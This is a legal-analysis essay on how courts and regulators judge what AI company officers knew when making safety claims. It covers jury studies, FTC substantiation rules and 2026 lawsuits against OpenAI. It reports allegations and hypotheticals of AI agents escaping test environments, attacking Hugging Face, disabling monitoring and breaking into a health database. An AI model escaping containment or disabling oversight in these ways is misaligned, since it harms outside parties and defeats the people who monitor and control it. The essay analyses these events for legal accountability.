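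Participants did fairly well when the evidence was clear. If John had looked into the bag, for instance, 81% said that he knew. They disagreed more when the evidence showed only that he was aware of a risk. In one such story, an uncle who associates with drug dealers pays John $100 to carry a bag across the border and says with a wink that it's just coffee. Across stories of this kind, 28% of the answers were "knowing", 40% "reckless" and 30% "negligent". Participants also tended to see awareness where there may have been none. In stories written to show negligence, 36% of the answers credited John with knowledge or awareness of the risk, and only 11% called him blameless.

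The researchers then told participants what John was thinking and asked for a verdict. When John thought there was a good chance the incriminating fact was true, 82% convicted him under a statute that mentioned no mental state. In another group, whose statute required him to act "knowingly", with the word in bold and defined underneath, 81% convicted him.

A final experiment suggested one reason. When participants were told that the crime required knowledge, 33% said that the suspicious John had it, compared with 18% of those who classified the same kind of story without having to give a verdict. The researchers lean toward thinking that people unconsciously adjust their findings about a defendant's mental state to fit the verdict they consider fair.

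Officer C, who wasn't sure the environments were sealed, could therefore be convicted of knowing that they weren't. The risk in a real trial is probably smaller than these numbers suggest. Participants decided alone, without lawyers' arguments or an instruction about reasonable doubt, and they were younger and better educated than the general population.

No character in these stories was quite like Officer D. The closest was a version of John who never suspected anything, and fewer than half of the participants convicted him. Jurors would probably convict D more often, because D saw the evidence and explained it away, and jurors who believe a merely careless person was aware could easily believe the same of D.

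There is much less evidence on willful blindness. The 2018 team mentioned early results in which most participants, when offered it as an option, saw it as a natural description of a defendant's conduct. Those results don't show whether jurors can apply the two-part test from *Global-Tech*, or tell deliberate avoidance from ordinary carelessness. Simons, who worked on both of the later studies, has good reason to want the doctrine suspended until there is better evidence. If most people would convict a defendant who had suspicions anyway, an instruction that lets them call suspicion plus avoidance "knowledge" may remove one of the few restraints on convicting.

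In five studies, *Contrasting Guilty Minds* (Mott and Solomon, 2026) found that mock jurors were less likely to say someone caused harm "knowingly" when the instructions also mentioned "recklessly", even if they could not choose "recklessly" as their answer. Mentioning "negligently" likewise made them less likely to say someone caused harm "recklessly". A lawyer defending an AI executive against a wire fraud charge might therefore want the judge to explain recklessness, even if nobody claims that recklessness is enough to convict.

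But clearer instructions can't solve the whole problem. Macleod argues in *Belief States in Criminal Law* that even when jurors follow their instructions exactly, their ordinary ideas of what someone "knew" depend more on context and moral judgment than courts assume.

### Could a brain scan do better?

For *Predicting the Knowledge–Recklessness Distinction in the Human Brain* (2017), Iris Vilares and colleagues scanned the brains of 40 people while they played a smuggling game. Players decided whether to carry a suitcase past a checkpoint. Sometimes they were certain it held contraband, and sometimes they knew only that it might. A computer program trained on the scans could predict with high accuracy which situation a player was in, though its success depended on how much the player had learned about the risks. *Detecting Mens Rea in the Brain* (Jones, Montague and Yaffe, 2020) presented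 the experiment to lawyers.

The result is some evidence that the law's distinction corresponds to a real difference in the brain, even if jurors struggle to apply it. But a court couldn't use the method to determine D's state of mind. The study scanned people as they decided, whereas a trial concerns what D thought months or years earlier. A scan at trial would show D's brain after D had learned about the escape and gone over the story with lawyers. The researchers could also check the program's answers because they had set the odds themselves, and nobody could check its answers that way for a real executive.

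### Not looking when looking is free

Psychologists and economists have had more success showing that people avoid inconvenient facts. In an experiment by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang (2007), each participant chose between taking $6, which left a stranger with $1, and taking $5, which gave the stranger $5 too. About 74% took the fair option. In a second version, there was a 50% chance that the stranger's two payments were swapped, so taking $6 might help the stranger. Participants could find out for free by clicking a button, but 44% didn't. Among those whose payments had not been swapped, only 38% took the fair option.

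Those groups were small, with 19 and 16 people making the choice. The 2023 meta-analysis by Vu and colleagues pooled variations on this experiment, which makes the finding much more secure. They also found that participants who chose to look were about 7 percentage points more generous than those who received the information automatically. A company that seeks out an audit has therefore given some evidence of good intentions, though it may also have commissioned the audit for show.

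These experiments support the law's suspicion of people like Officer B, but they can't show what B was thinking. Dana and colleagues found avoidance by comparing groups. Any one participant who didn't click might have been bored, just as B might really have thought the audit pointless. Avoidance could also be more or less common at an AI company than in these experiments. An officer's legal duties and the chance of questions from colleagues should make it less likely, but a real audit takes weeks and can delay a product, so an officer should also have more reason to avoid one.

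### Optimism that hardens into fraud

The law professor Donald Langevoort argued in *Organized Illusions* (1997) that companies can mislead investors without anyone deciding to lie. Optimism helps a business by keeping employees committed and reassuring customers, and confident people tend to win promotions. Subordinates soften bad news as they pass it up, and managers who have committed themselves to a plan read ambiguous results in its favor. The chief executive may therefore make a false public statement while sincerely believing it. Rules that require scienter do not cover such a statement, however much harm it does. On this theory, D might be a typical corporate officer.

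There is good evidence that executives can be sincerely overconfident. In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013) asked finance chiefs for ranges they were 80% sure would contain the stock market's return. The actual return fell within those ranges only 36% of the time. The executives had little to gain by answering dishonestly.

Overconfidence can also lead to deliberate lies. Catherine Schrand and Sarah Zechman (2012), in *Executive Overconfidence and the Slippery Slope to Financial Misreporting*, examined 49 companies that had faced SEC enforcement over their accounts. They judged that about a quarter of the misstatements met the legal standard for intent. In the other three-quarters, the first misstatement reflected optimism that wasn't necessarily intentional. But when results fell short of what executives had hoped for, they had to admit it or hide it with a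 larger misstatement.

D could follow the same path. Suppose D sincerely calls the environments sealed in January. By June, the logs contain 30 more unexplained connections, and an engineer has traced one to an agent on the internet. If D then repeats the January claim instead of correcting it, D is in the same position as Officer A. A scienter rule could cover the June statement but not the January one, on which customers may already have relied.

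The study covers only companies that the SEC pursued, so it leaves out optimists who corrected themselves or were lucky. The researchers also had to infer intent from records after the fact, which courts find difficult too. The comparison with safety is imperfect because companies report their accounts every quarter and missing revenue eventually shows, while a weak safeguard may go years without a visible failure. An officer could therefore remain sincerely wrong about safety for much longer.

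One objection to Langevoort is that competition should punish companies that fool themselves. He thought that optimism might do a company more good than harm, in which case competition would preserve it. His answer is stronger for safety than for sales forecasts, because much of the harm from an escaped agent would fall on outsiders, like the patient whose records it published. In *Taking Behavioralism Too Seriously?* (2002), Gregory Mitchell objects more broadly to legal theories built on psychology. He argues that biases found in laboratories vary between people and situations, and that experience and incentives can reduce them. That is a good reason not to assume that any particular company is deluded.

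A third, practical difficulty is that a liar can also claim to have been optimistic. Economists have a partial remedy. *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (Malmendier and Tate, 2005) classed chief executives as overconfident if they kept valuable stock options long after a cautious person would have cashed them in. But an AI officer who keeps shares shows confidence that the company will prosper, which is different from believing that its environments are sealed. Jurors in the Holmes trial seem to have drawn a similar distinction.

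### Reading the log after the escape

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate, after an event, how foreseeable it was. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked some participants whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding at a drawbridge. Only 24% said yes. Others learned that the city had not taken the precaution and a flood had followed, and 57% of them found the city negligent. An instruction warning jurors about hindsight made no significant difference.

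Judges show hindsight bias too. *Inside the Judicial Mind* (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2001) reports that 167 federal magistrate judges tended to think they would have predicted whichever outcome of an appeal they had been told about. The bias may also have inflated the convictions in the 2018 experiments because, as Ginther and colleagues acknowledge, every story ended by confirming that the incriminating fact was true.

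The bias is a particular danger for Officers D and E. Before the escape, 6 unusual connections in 400 runs could have been a logging fault. Afterwards they look like a warning, so E's careful investigation may seem negligent, and D's mistake may seem "so obvious" that it meets the test for severe recklessness. The problem is probably worse for AI than for floods, because a city can consult decades of river records, but nobody has much experience of how often such a log means that an agent has escaped.

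Judges in securities cases often say that investors may not plead "fraud by hindsight". In "Fraud by Hindsight", Gulati, Rachlinski and Langevoort (2004) argue that judges use the phrase mainly to dismiss complaints they consider weak, without correcting for hindsight bias. Such dismissals may protect D, but they also protect A.

A better check would be to show the log to engineers who don't know about the escape and ask what they would have concluded. If most of them saw a logging fault, D's explanation would be easier to believe. The company could also have written down, before testing began, how many unexplained connections would stop a release. If it had set the limit at three, jurors could tell without hindsight that six was a warning.

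## Can a safety claim be unlawful whatever its maker believed?

Consumer law avoids having to decide what an officer believed. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, treats a factual advertising claim as deceptive if the company didn't already have good evidence for it, even if the claim is true and everyone at the company believes it. Lawyers call this evidence substantiation.

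### Sunburn lotion and pomegranate juice

The FTC first set out the rule in 1972, in a case about Un-Burn, a lotion that Pfizer advertised as numbing sunburned skin. The commissioners dismissed the complaint because the agency's lawyers hadn't proved that Pfizer's evidence was inadequate, but held that a seller needs a reasonable basis for its factual claims. They reasoned that a manufacturer can test a product once, whereas making every customer test it would be wasteful. The argument is stronger for AI agents, because most customers couldn't test an agent's safeguards.

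In a later policy statement, the FTC (1984) gave a second reason. A company that makes an objective claim implies that it has a reasonable basis for it, and customers would be less likely to rely on the claim if they knew there was none. The company must have the evidence before the advertisement runs. Later research that proves the claim true doesn't undo the violation, although the FTC says a lawsuit is often inappropriate in that case.

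The amount of evidence depends first on the advertisement. A company that says "tests prove" must have at least the tests it mentions. If the advertisement doesn't suggest any particular level of support, the FTC weighs six factors:

- the type of claim
- the product
- the consequences if the claim is false
- the benefits if it is true
- the cost of getting the evidence
- how much evidence experts in the field think is reasonable

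The FTC attached this statement to its decision against Thompson Medical, which sold the arthritis rub Aspercreme. After weighing the factors, the commissioners required two well-controlled clinical tests before the company could claim that such a product worked. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the decision in 1986.

In 2015 the same court considered POM Wonderful, a much better-funded advertiser that sells pomegranate juice. POM, its owners and a sister company had spent more than $35 million on over a hundred medical studies. In one, ten patients drank the juice for a year and nine did not, and a measure of plaque in the drinkers' arteries fell by up to 30%. Two larger randomized studies, with 73 and 289 participants, then found no significant difference between juice and a placebo. POM kept advertising the 30% figure without mentioning the larger studies.

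In *POM Wonderful LLC, et al v. FTC*, Srinivasan (2015) upheld the FTC's finding that POM needed at least one randomized controlled trial before claiming that its products treat or prevent disease. POM objected that such trials are expensive, but the court answered that a company that can't afford one can make a weaker claim and disclose the limits of its research. Words like "promising" and "preliminary" don't disclose those limits, in the FTC's view, when the rest of the advertisement is unequivocally positive, but a statement that the evidence is inconclusive might.

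POM won on one point when the court held that the FTC had gone too far under the First Amendment by requiring two trials to support any future claim about any disease. If one excellent trial showed that a supplement prevented a disease, the order could keep consumers from learning something true and useful. An overly strict standard for AI safety claims could do similar damage by discouraging companies from publishing good but incomplete test results.

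### Scanners, detectors and facial recognition

The FTC has applied the rule to several companies that sell AI products. All three companies in the table settled, so the violations remain allegations, and no court has ruled on how much evidence an AI claim needs.

| Company | Claim | Evidence, according to the FTC | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolv, weapons scanners | Detects all weapons and ignores harmless items | Scanners missed weapons in schools and flagged laptops and water bottles | Ban on misrepresenting performance or tests; some schools could cancel contracts |
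| Workado, AI text detector | Over 98% accurate on all types of AI text | About 53% accurate on non-academic AI text | Future accuracy claims need reliable evidence; notice to customers |
| IntelliVision, facial recognition | Free of racial and gender bias; among the most accurate | No adequate support | Consent order |

Workado's case shows how an accuracy figure can be right in one setting and badly wrong in another. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the company's model could accurately classify only academic writing, but its customers mostly submitted marketing copy. They would have expected about 2 mistakes in 100 texts and could have got 47. The proposed order also required Workado to describe its evidence on its website within a day of making a claim, which would let outsiders check the claim without suing. Workado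 paid no penalty, according to the law firm Benesch. Akin Gump's *FTC Continues Efforts Against Deceptive AI Practices* is the source for IntelliVision's alleged claims.

Evolv's case is closer to AI safety. The FTC alleged that in October 2022 its scanners missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. School officials then raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. Like the investors suing Evolv, the FTC objected to its claim that a "fully independent third party" had tested the scanners. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) summarizes the allegation that Evolv helped design the experiment, worked with the testers to remove unfavorable findings, and sponsored lunches at the testers' conferences. AI companies also cite outside evaluators. A company that chose the tests and edited the results would take a similar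 risk if it called the evaluation independent, even if its staff thought their edits made the report more accurate.

### What changed in 2026?

Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman in 2025, has narrowed the agency's approach to AI in one respect. In December 2025 the FTC set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, a company whose writing assistant could produce fake product reviews. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order Pursuant to White House AI*, the commissioners found that the facts alleged in the complaint didn't violate section 5 and that the order unduly burdened innovation. But the order mainly concerned what customers might do with Rytr's tool rather than what Rytr claimed about it, so the reversal doesn't change the substantiation rule.

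The FTC has kept pursuing false claims about AI. In January 2026 it resolved a case against Growth Cave. DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving "AI-washing"* (2026) treats the case as evidence that this enforcement is continuing. In August the FTC (2026) finalized orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 to settle charges that they deceived customers about an AI marketing service called "Active Listening".

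A July 2026 proposal by the FTC (2026) is more of a departure. It suggests that AI companies may be deceiving customers if they distort a model's answers for ideological reasons without saying so. The theory depends on the companies' own marketing. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) explains that the agency reads this marketing as a promise of the best answer the technology can give. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) object that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth".

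That objection is serious when the disputed answer is political, but much weaker against a demand for test records. And if the FTC is willing to find an implied promise of accuracy in a chatbot's general marketing, it would be hard to explain why a page headed "Safety" contains no implied promise.

The FTC has asked AI companies about safety before. In 2023 it demanded OpenAI's public statements about its products' risks, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms*. In September 2025 it opened an inquiry that would make several chatbot companies reveal how they view children's safety (Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025)). But none of the cases described here concerns a frontier developer's claims about escaping agents or catastrophe. (Some states have sued AI companies over safety claims under their own consumer laws.)

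### Three safety claims

Suppose the hypothetical company advertises to hospitals that it tests its agents "in sealed environments". Customers would take this to mean that the tests happened and that someone made sure nothing could get out. The company would need records of the tests, some evidence that the seals held (such as failed attempts by its own engineers to break out), and an explanation for any outside connection. A log showing six unexplained connections in 400 runs is closer to evidence against the claim.

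Officer C fails the test because C has only thin evidence and knows it. D fails too. D has an explanation for the log and finds it convincing, but the FTC's guidance defines a reasonable basis as "objective evidence that supports the claim", and D never asked an engineer to check. B, who canceled the audit, has no better evidence than D and also fails. The FTC doesn't have to decide whether any of them is lying, which is an advantage of this rule over doctrines that depend on scienter. Even if the six connections turned out to be logging faults and the claim was true, all three would still have broken the law by publishing it before they had objective evidence for it.

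Officer E may have had a reasonable basis for the claim. Suppose E had engineers trace each connection and try to break out, and they wrongly concluded that the environments were sealed. That investigation would suffice if experts considered it adequate. But section 5 also covers false claims, and this one was false because an agent did reach the internet. The FTC could therefore still seek an order against the company, however careful E had been.

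The claim "Our agents are safe" is harder to judge. A hospital would probably expect the company to have found the likely ways an agent could expose patient records and tested its safeguards against them, though few customers would take the claim to mean that nothing can go wrong. Most of the six factors favor demanding a lot of evidence, since a false claim could hurt many people and an audit would mean little more than a few weeks' delay. Expert opinion is the difficult factor, because AI researchers have no test for whether an agent is safe that is as settled as the one for heart disease, where specialists broadly agree that a claim of prevention needs a randomized trial.

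Even if 400 test runs produced no escapes, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75% per run. (By a standard approximation, the upper limit at 95% confidence is 3 divided by the number of runs.) At that rate, a hospital that ran the agents 10,000 times a year could see about 75 escapes a year. The test results would therefore support the claim "we found no escapes in 400 tests" much better than the claim "safe".

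The same arithmetic makes "low risk of catastrophe" almost impossible to substantiate by counting clean test runs. To show that the chance is below one in a million per run, a company would need about 3 million clean runs, in tests that resemble the conditions in which a catastrophe might happen. It would have to rely instead on an argument about what its models can do and how well its safeguards work. It could fairly publish that argument as its own judgment and add that experts have no accepted way to measure the risk. If it wrote "our evaluations show that the risk of catastrophe is low", it would be claiming to have evidence that probably doesn't exist anywhere yet.

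### What counts as advertising?

The rule covers only objective claims, so nobody has to substantiate puffery such as "We take safety extremely seriously". But the FTC considers the overall impression an advertisement makes, and an advertisement makes a factual claim if a significant minority of reasonable consumers would see one in it. One POM advertisement showed an intravenous tube running through a bottle of juice above the words "Life support". The text said that the juice's antioxidants fight the causes of heart disease, and the court agreed that the advertisement as a whole claimed the juice helps prevent it, even though the image and slogan might sound like a joke. "Responsible by design" might likewise become a factual claim if it appeared above a chart of test results.

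The First Amendment sets another limit. Governments may ban misleading commercial speech altogether, but the amendment protects other speech, including many honest mistakes about public affairs. AI companies make safety claims in sales brochures, but also in research papers, essays and testimony to legislators.

The best-known case on the boundary between commercial speech and public debate is *Kasky v. Nike*. In the 1990s critics accused Nike of tolerating abusive conditions in the Asian factories that made its shoes. Nike defended itself in press releases and in letters to newspapers and universities. Marc Kasky, an activist in California, sued under that state's consumer laws, alleging that some of Nike's statements were false. In 2002 the California Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, that the statements could be commercial speech because Nike was describing its own operations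 to an audience that included its customers. The dissenters thought it unfair that Nike could be liable for an innocent error in a public debate while its critics could not. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it in 2003 without deciding the question, and Nike settled for $1.5 million.

Under the California test, a statement about sealed environments on the AI company's website would very likely be commercial speech, even if the company published it to answer a journalist. An essay by its chief executive arguing that Congress should not regulate AI would be mostly political speech. A single false sentence in that essay about the company's own tests would be hard to classify. Courts outside California don't have to follow *Kasky*.

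### Who can sue, and who pays?

Customers can't sue under the FTC Act, but they can sue under state consumer laws. In many states, a private plaintiff has to prove that a claim is false, not just that the company lacked evidence for it. A California appeals court ruled this way in 2003, in a consumer group's suit against a maker of homeopathic remedies. It reasoned that the legislature had given only public officials the power to demand substantiation. A hospital could therefore sue over the word "sealed" once it could prove that an agent had escaped, but until then it might have no case even if it knew that nobody at the company had checked the seals. A claim that "tests prove" something is easier to attack, because it is false if the tests don't prove it.

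The FTC's own difficulty is getting money. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the agency can't obtain refunds under the provision it had used for decades to seek them in court. Companies can still agree to pay, as Cox did, and a company that violates a final FTC order can face penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. But a first unsupported claim usually leads to an order to stop.

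Such an order can bind officers personally. Matthew Tupper, POM's president, argued that he didn't have the final say over its advertisements and that the FTC hadn't proved he knew they were misleading. The court held that his direct participation in the advertising and his authority over it were enough. His knowledge was irrelevant because the FTC wanted only an order about future conduct. C, D and even E could face a similar order if they approved the claim about sealed environments.

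When the FTC wants an individual to pay, state of mind matters again. Under a test from *FTC v. Amy Travel* (1989), a Seventh Circuit case about vacation packages sold by telephone, the agency has to show that the person:

- knew about the misrepresentations,
- was recklessly indifferent to whether the statements were true, or
- was aware of a high probability of fraud and intentionally avoided the truth.

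Officer A knew. B had suspicions and canceled the audit, so B probably meets the third description, which closely resembles willful blindness. The FTC could argue that C was recklessly indifferent. D had no remaining doubt, so D shouldn't have to pay, although judges treat close involvement in a company's advertising as evidence that a person knew what was wrong with it.

The FTC has another way to seek refunds after it wins a final order, but it must first persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was "dishonest or fraudulent". That test is hard to apply to D, who was careless but sincere.

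## What do the 2026 lawsuits over AI safety claims have to prove?

In 2026, several state attorneys general sued OpenAI under their own states' consumer protection laws. Florida sued in June, eight more states sued on October 14, and California sued on November 16. Four nonprofits also sued OpenAI and four other developers on November 12. None of these cases has reached trial, so most of the facts below are allegations.

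### California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says OpenAI had misled the public about how well it controlled such tests.

As Bonta describes them in the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI's assurances were much like the hypothetical company's claim about sealed environments and constant monitoring. OpenAI allegedly told the public that it monitored its models robustly, tested them under strict control, and used environments strong enough to stop them from breaking out. Bonta alleges that the truth was different:

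- In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computing resources.
- OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.
- During testing, OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards that it builds into the models it releases.
- OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests.

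He also alleges that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous AI capabilities, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that he also said OpenAI has published technical and independent reports since July and strengthened its safeguards. The comparison with other labs may help OpenAI argue that its testing was no more careless than its rivals', but it is a weak answer to the charge of deception, because escapes at other labs don't make OpenAI's statements about its own environments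 true.

### Fraudulent without fraud

Section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, as well as misleading advertising. Fraud is easier to prove under this law than in a suit for deceit. In a 1983 case about advertisements for sugary cereals, the California Supreme Court asked only whether members of the public were likely to be deceived. It confirmed in a 2009 tobacco case that a court can order a company to stop a misleading practice without proof that the company knew its statements were false.

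The usual justification is that the statute is meant to protect the public from a practice, not to compensate victims. The statute doesn't allow damages, and the attorney general doesn't have to find a customer who relied on the statement. California could therefore win even if everyone at OpenAI had been as sincere as Officer D or as careful as Officer E.

The false advertising law, section 17500, does require that the company knew or should have known its statement was misleading. On the first page of his complaint, Bonta cites only section 17200 and public nuisance law. He doesn't cite section 17500 or SB 53, California's frontier AI law, which has its own rule about misleading safety statements.

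OpenAI's best defenses to the deception claim are probably that a promise of "appropriate safeguards" is puffery, that a policy document describes what a company aims to do, and that people don't choose a chatbot because of how its maker runs experiments. The puffery argument would be weak against a checkable claim such as constant oversight. The other two are more serious, and much will depend on the exact wording of each assurance and where OpenAI published it.

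### Why allege knowledge anyway?

Bonta says in his opening paragraphs that OpenAI acted "knowingly" and tested models "it knew to be dangerous". He has at least three legal reasons to allege this, even though section 17200 doesn't require him to.

One is the size of the penalty. A judge can impose up to $2,500 for each violation and must consider whether the misconduct was willful. The total also depends on what the judge counts as a violation. If each of 80 escapes counted once against each of the two OpenAI entities that Bonta sued, the maximum would be $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. If the judge instead counted a million customers who had each seen a misleading assurance, again once against each entity, the maximum would be $5 billion. In 2022, a California appeals court approved about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh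 implants, at $1,250 per violation.

California is also suing OpenAI for public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole community shares, such as the use of a road. In 2017, a California appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes when they knew it was hazardous. A company whose own operations endanger the public can also be liable for carelessness, so California may not need to prove that OpenAI knew of the danger. But proving it would make it harder for OpenAI to argue that nuisance law doesn't apply.

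Knowledge can also matter to whether a practice is "unfair" under section 17200. California courts disagree about the test for unfairness, but under one version they weigh the harm against the company's reasons and motives. A judge would probably have less sympathy for a company that knew its agents could escape and kept testing to stay ahead of competitors than for one that didn't know.

If OpenAI shows that nobody noticed the escape until Hugging Face called, it has a good defense to a charge of lying about the attack, but it also provides evidence that its claim of robust monitoring was false. The hypothetical company would be in the same position. If Officer D sincerely said that nobody knew an agent had reached the internet, a customer could answer that the company had promised to watch for that.

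OpenAI might also argue that the attack was unforeseeable, since its agent got into Hugging Face's servers through a previously unknown vulnerability. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He says that OpenAI was well aware that its models behave unpredictably, and that the models are good at finding new vulnerabilities. If OpenAI knew they were good at this, it could hardly have been surprised that they found one, even if nobody could have predicted which. Hindsight may still make the danger look more obvious than it was. A judge, not a jury, decides section 17200 cases in California, but the experiments on hindsight bias found it in judges too.

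### Nine states and a chatbot

Florida and the eight states that sued in October are mainly concerned with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot.

Florida made the most direct accusation of lying. According to Fischer's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company concealed serious risks*, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly released and "aggressively marketed" ChatGPT while concealing serious risks. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, said the company had suppressed internal safety warnings. The state sued only under Florida law and asked for a jury. Its ten counts include deceptive practices, and the state wants a court to declare ChatGPT a public nuisance.

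OpenAI moved Florida's suit to federal court on July 2, arguing that a count about collecting data from children under 13 depended on a federal privacy law (Tom's Hardware, *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*). A federal judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Florida then asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*).

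The eight states allege that ChatGPT hurts children and deceives adults by giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia and coaching people to harm themselves or others. *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*, from the Arizona Attorney General's Office, presents that state's case as one about deception over ChatGPT's safety. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

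These complaints combine ChatGPT's outputs with OpenAI's own statements about safety. Bad medical advice from the chatbot is an output, which becomes evidence about a safety statement if OpenAI had told parents or patients that ChatGPT was safe for them. Even then, a few terrible conversations wouldn't necessarily make the statement false. Suppose, for illustration, that people have a billion conversations a day with ChatGPT and one in a million goes badly wrong. That would be 1,000 harmful conversations a day, but a reasonable customer might still accept that the product is "safe" in the way a car is safe. If OpenAI had made a specific promise, such as that ChatGPT directs suicidal teenagers to help, the states could test how often ChatGPT did so.

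Arizona and Florida, like California, can stop a misleading practice without proving that the company meant to deceive anyone. Both states reserve civil penalties for "willful" violations, but their consumer statutes count a violation as willful if the company knew *or should have known* that its conduct was deceptive. In *Cheek*, the case of the pilot who said his wages weren't income, "willful" required actual knowledge of a legal duty. A sincere but unreasonable belief could therefore defeat a tax charge, but it would not protect an AI company from civil penalties in either state. Officer D should have known about the leak, so D's company could face civil penalties for a willful violation.

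Altman's own state of mind may matter more than the company's, because Florida named him personally. Florida's statute requires courts to give great weight to federal decisions on the FTC Act, so a judge might apply the *Amy Travel* test before making him pay. Carelessness alone would not meet that test. Uthmeier had also widened his investigation of OpenAI to consider criminal charges (Rohrer (2026), in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). If he brought a charge that required intent to deceive, honest belief would be a defense.

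### Suing companies for what they admit

The nonprofits Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under section 17200, seeking an injunction rather than money. They announced the suit as an attempt to stop the development of advanced AI (Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026)).

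California accuses OpenAI of reassuring the public too much. The nonprofits, by contrast, begin Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* by praising the companies' candor, writing that the defendants "have been frank" about the danger and that their warnings "are not wrong". They quote Altman saying in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", and they cite the roughly 25% chance that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives to things going "really, really badly". They also cite Anthropic's warning to investors that a catastrophic accident might be uninsurable.

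Warnings like these would help Anthropic against an investor who claimed to have been misled. The nonprofits instead use them as evidence that the companies know they have no reliable way to control their systems and are building more powerful ones anyway. If that is true and the risk is unjustifiable, the companies' state of mind resembles recklessness as the Model Penal Code defines it. This conduct isn't deception, because the companies have told people about the risk.

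To win, the nonprofits would therefore probably have to prove that the companies' conduct is unlawful or unfair. They say that AI systems are already "autonomously breaking the law", for example by getting into a government health database in Australia. Under the "unlawful" part of section 17200, a plaintiff has to prove a violation of some other law, including whatever state of mind that law requires. California's main computer crime statute mostly punishes people who *knowingly* gain access without permission. If an agent broke into a database and no employee knew, the nonprofits would have to find someone else whose knowledge counts as the company's, or persuade the court to treat the agent's behavior as the company's own knowing act.

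The nonprofits face another obstacle that Bonta doesn't. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice. The California Supreme Court eased this in 2023, when it accepted that a doctors' association could qualify by diverting its staff's time to counter an insurer's policy. These groups may be able to say something similar about their work on AI. A judge might still refuse to decide whether five companies may keep developing AI, on the ground that legislators should make such a decision. (A separate suit against the directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company, concerns what directors should have known.)

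### Lying, avoidance, thin evidence or carelessness?

| Suit | What the defendants allegedly did | State of mind needed for an injunction | Where knowledge could matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| California v. OpenAI | Promised secure tests and robust monitoring it didn't have | None for a misleading statement | Size of penalties; nuisance; unfairness |
| Eight states v. OpenAI | Misled people about ChatGPT's safety | None for a misleading statement, in Arizona at least | "Willful" penalties in Arizona, where "should have known" is enough |
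| Florida v. OpenAI and Altman | Hid known risks and suppressed warnings | None for a misleading statement | Altman's personal liability; possible criminal charges |
| Nonprofits v. five developers | Kept building systems they admit they can't control | None for unfairness; depends on the other law for "unlawful" conduct | Any borrowed law that requires knowledge |

Florida's allegation about suppressed warnings is the clearest charge of lying, but "suppressed" could describe quite different events. A manager who deleted a warning because it was true and would hurt sales would resemble Officer A. Managers who read the warning, thought it exaggerated and released the product would resemble Officer D, even if they judged it badly. A court would have to find that the people who approved the marketing believed the warnings, and internal messages would be the best evidence of that.

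In California's case, the charge of lying depends mostly on when OpenAI learned of the escapes. Suppose its staff had recorded 30 of the 80 before the company last assured the public that its environments were secure. Anyone who had read those records and approved the assurance would have known it was false. If OpenAI found all 80 by going through old logs after July, the escapes would be strong evidence about the quality of its safeguards, but they wouldn't show what anyone believed when the company made its earlier promises.

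The same goes for later disclosures that Bonta cites. OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company had disabled monitoring, and in November it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Neither disclosure shows what OpenAI knew in June. But if the company repeated an unqualified claim of robust monitoring after learning these things, that claim would be much harder to call an honest mistake.

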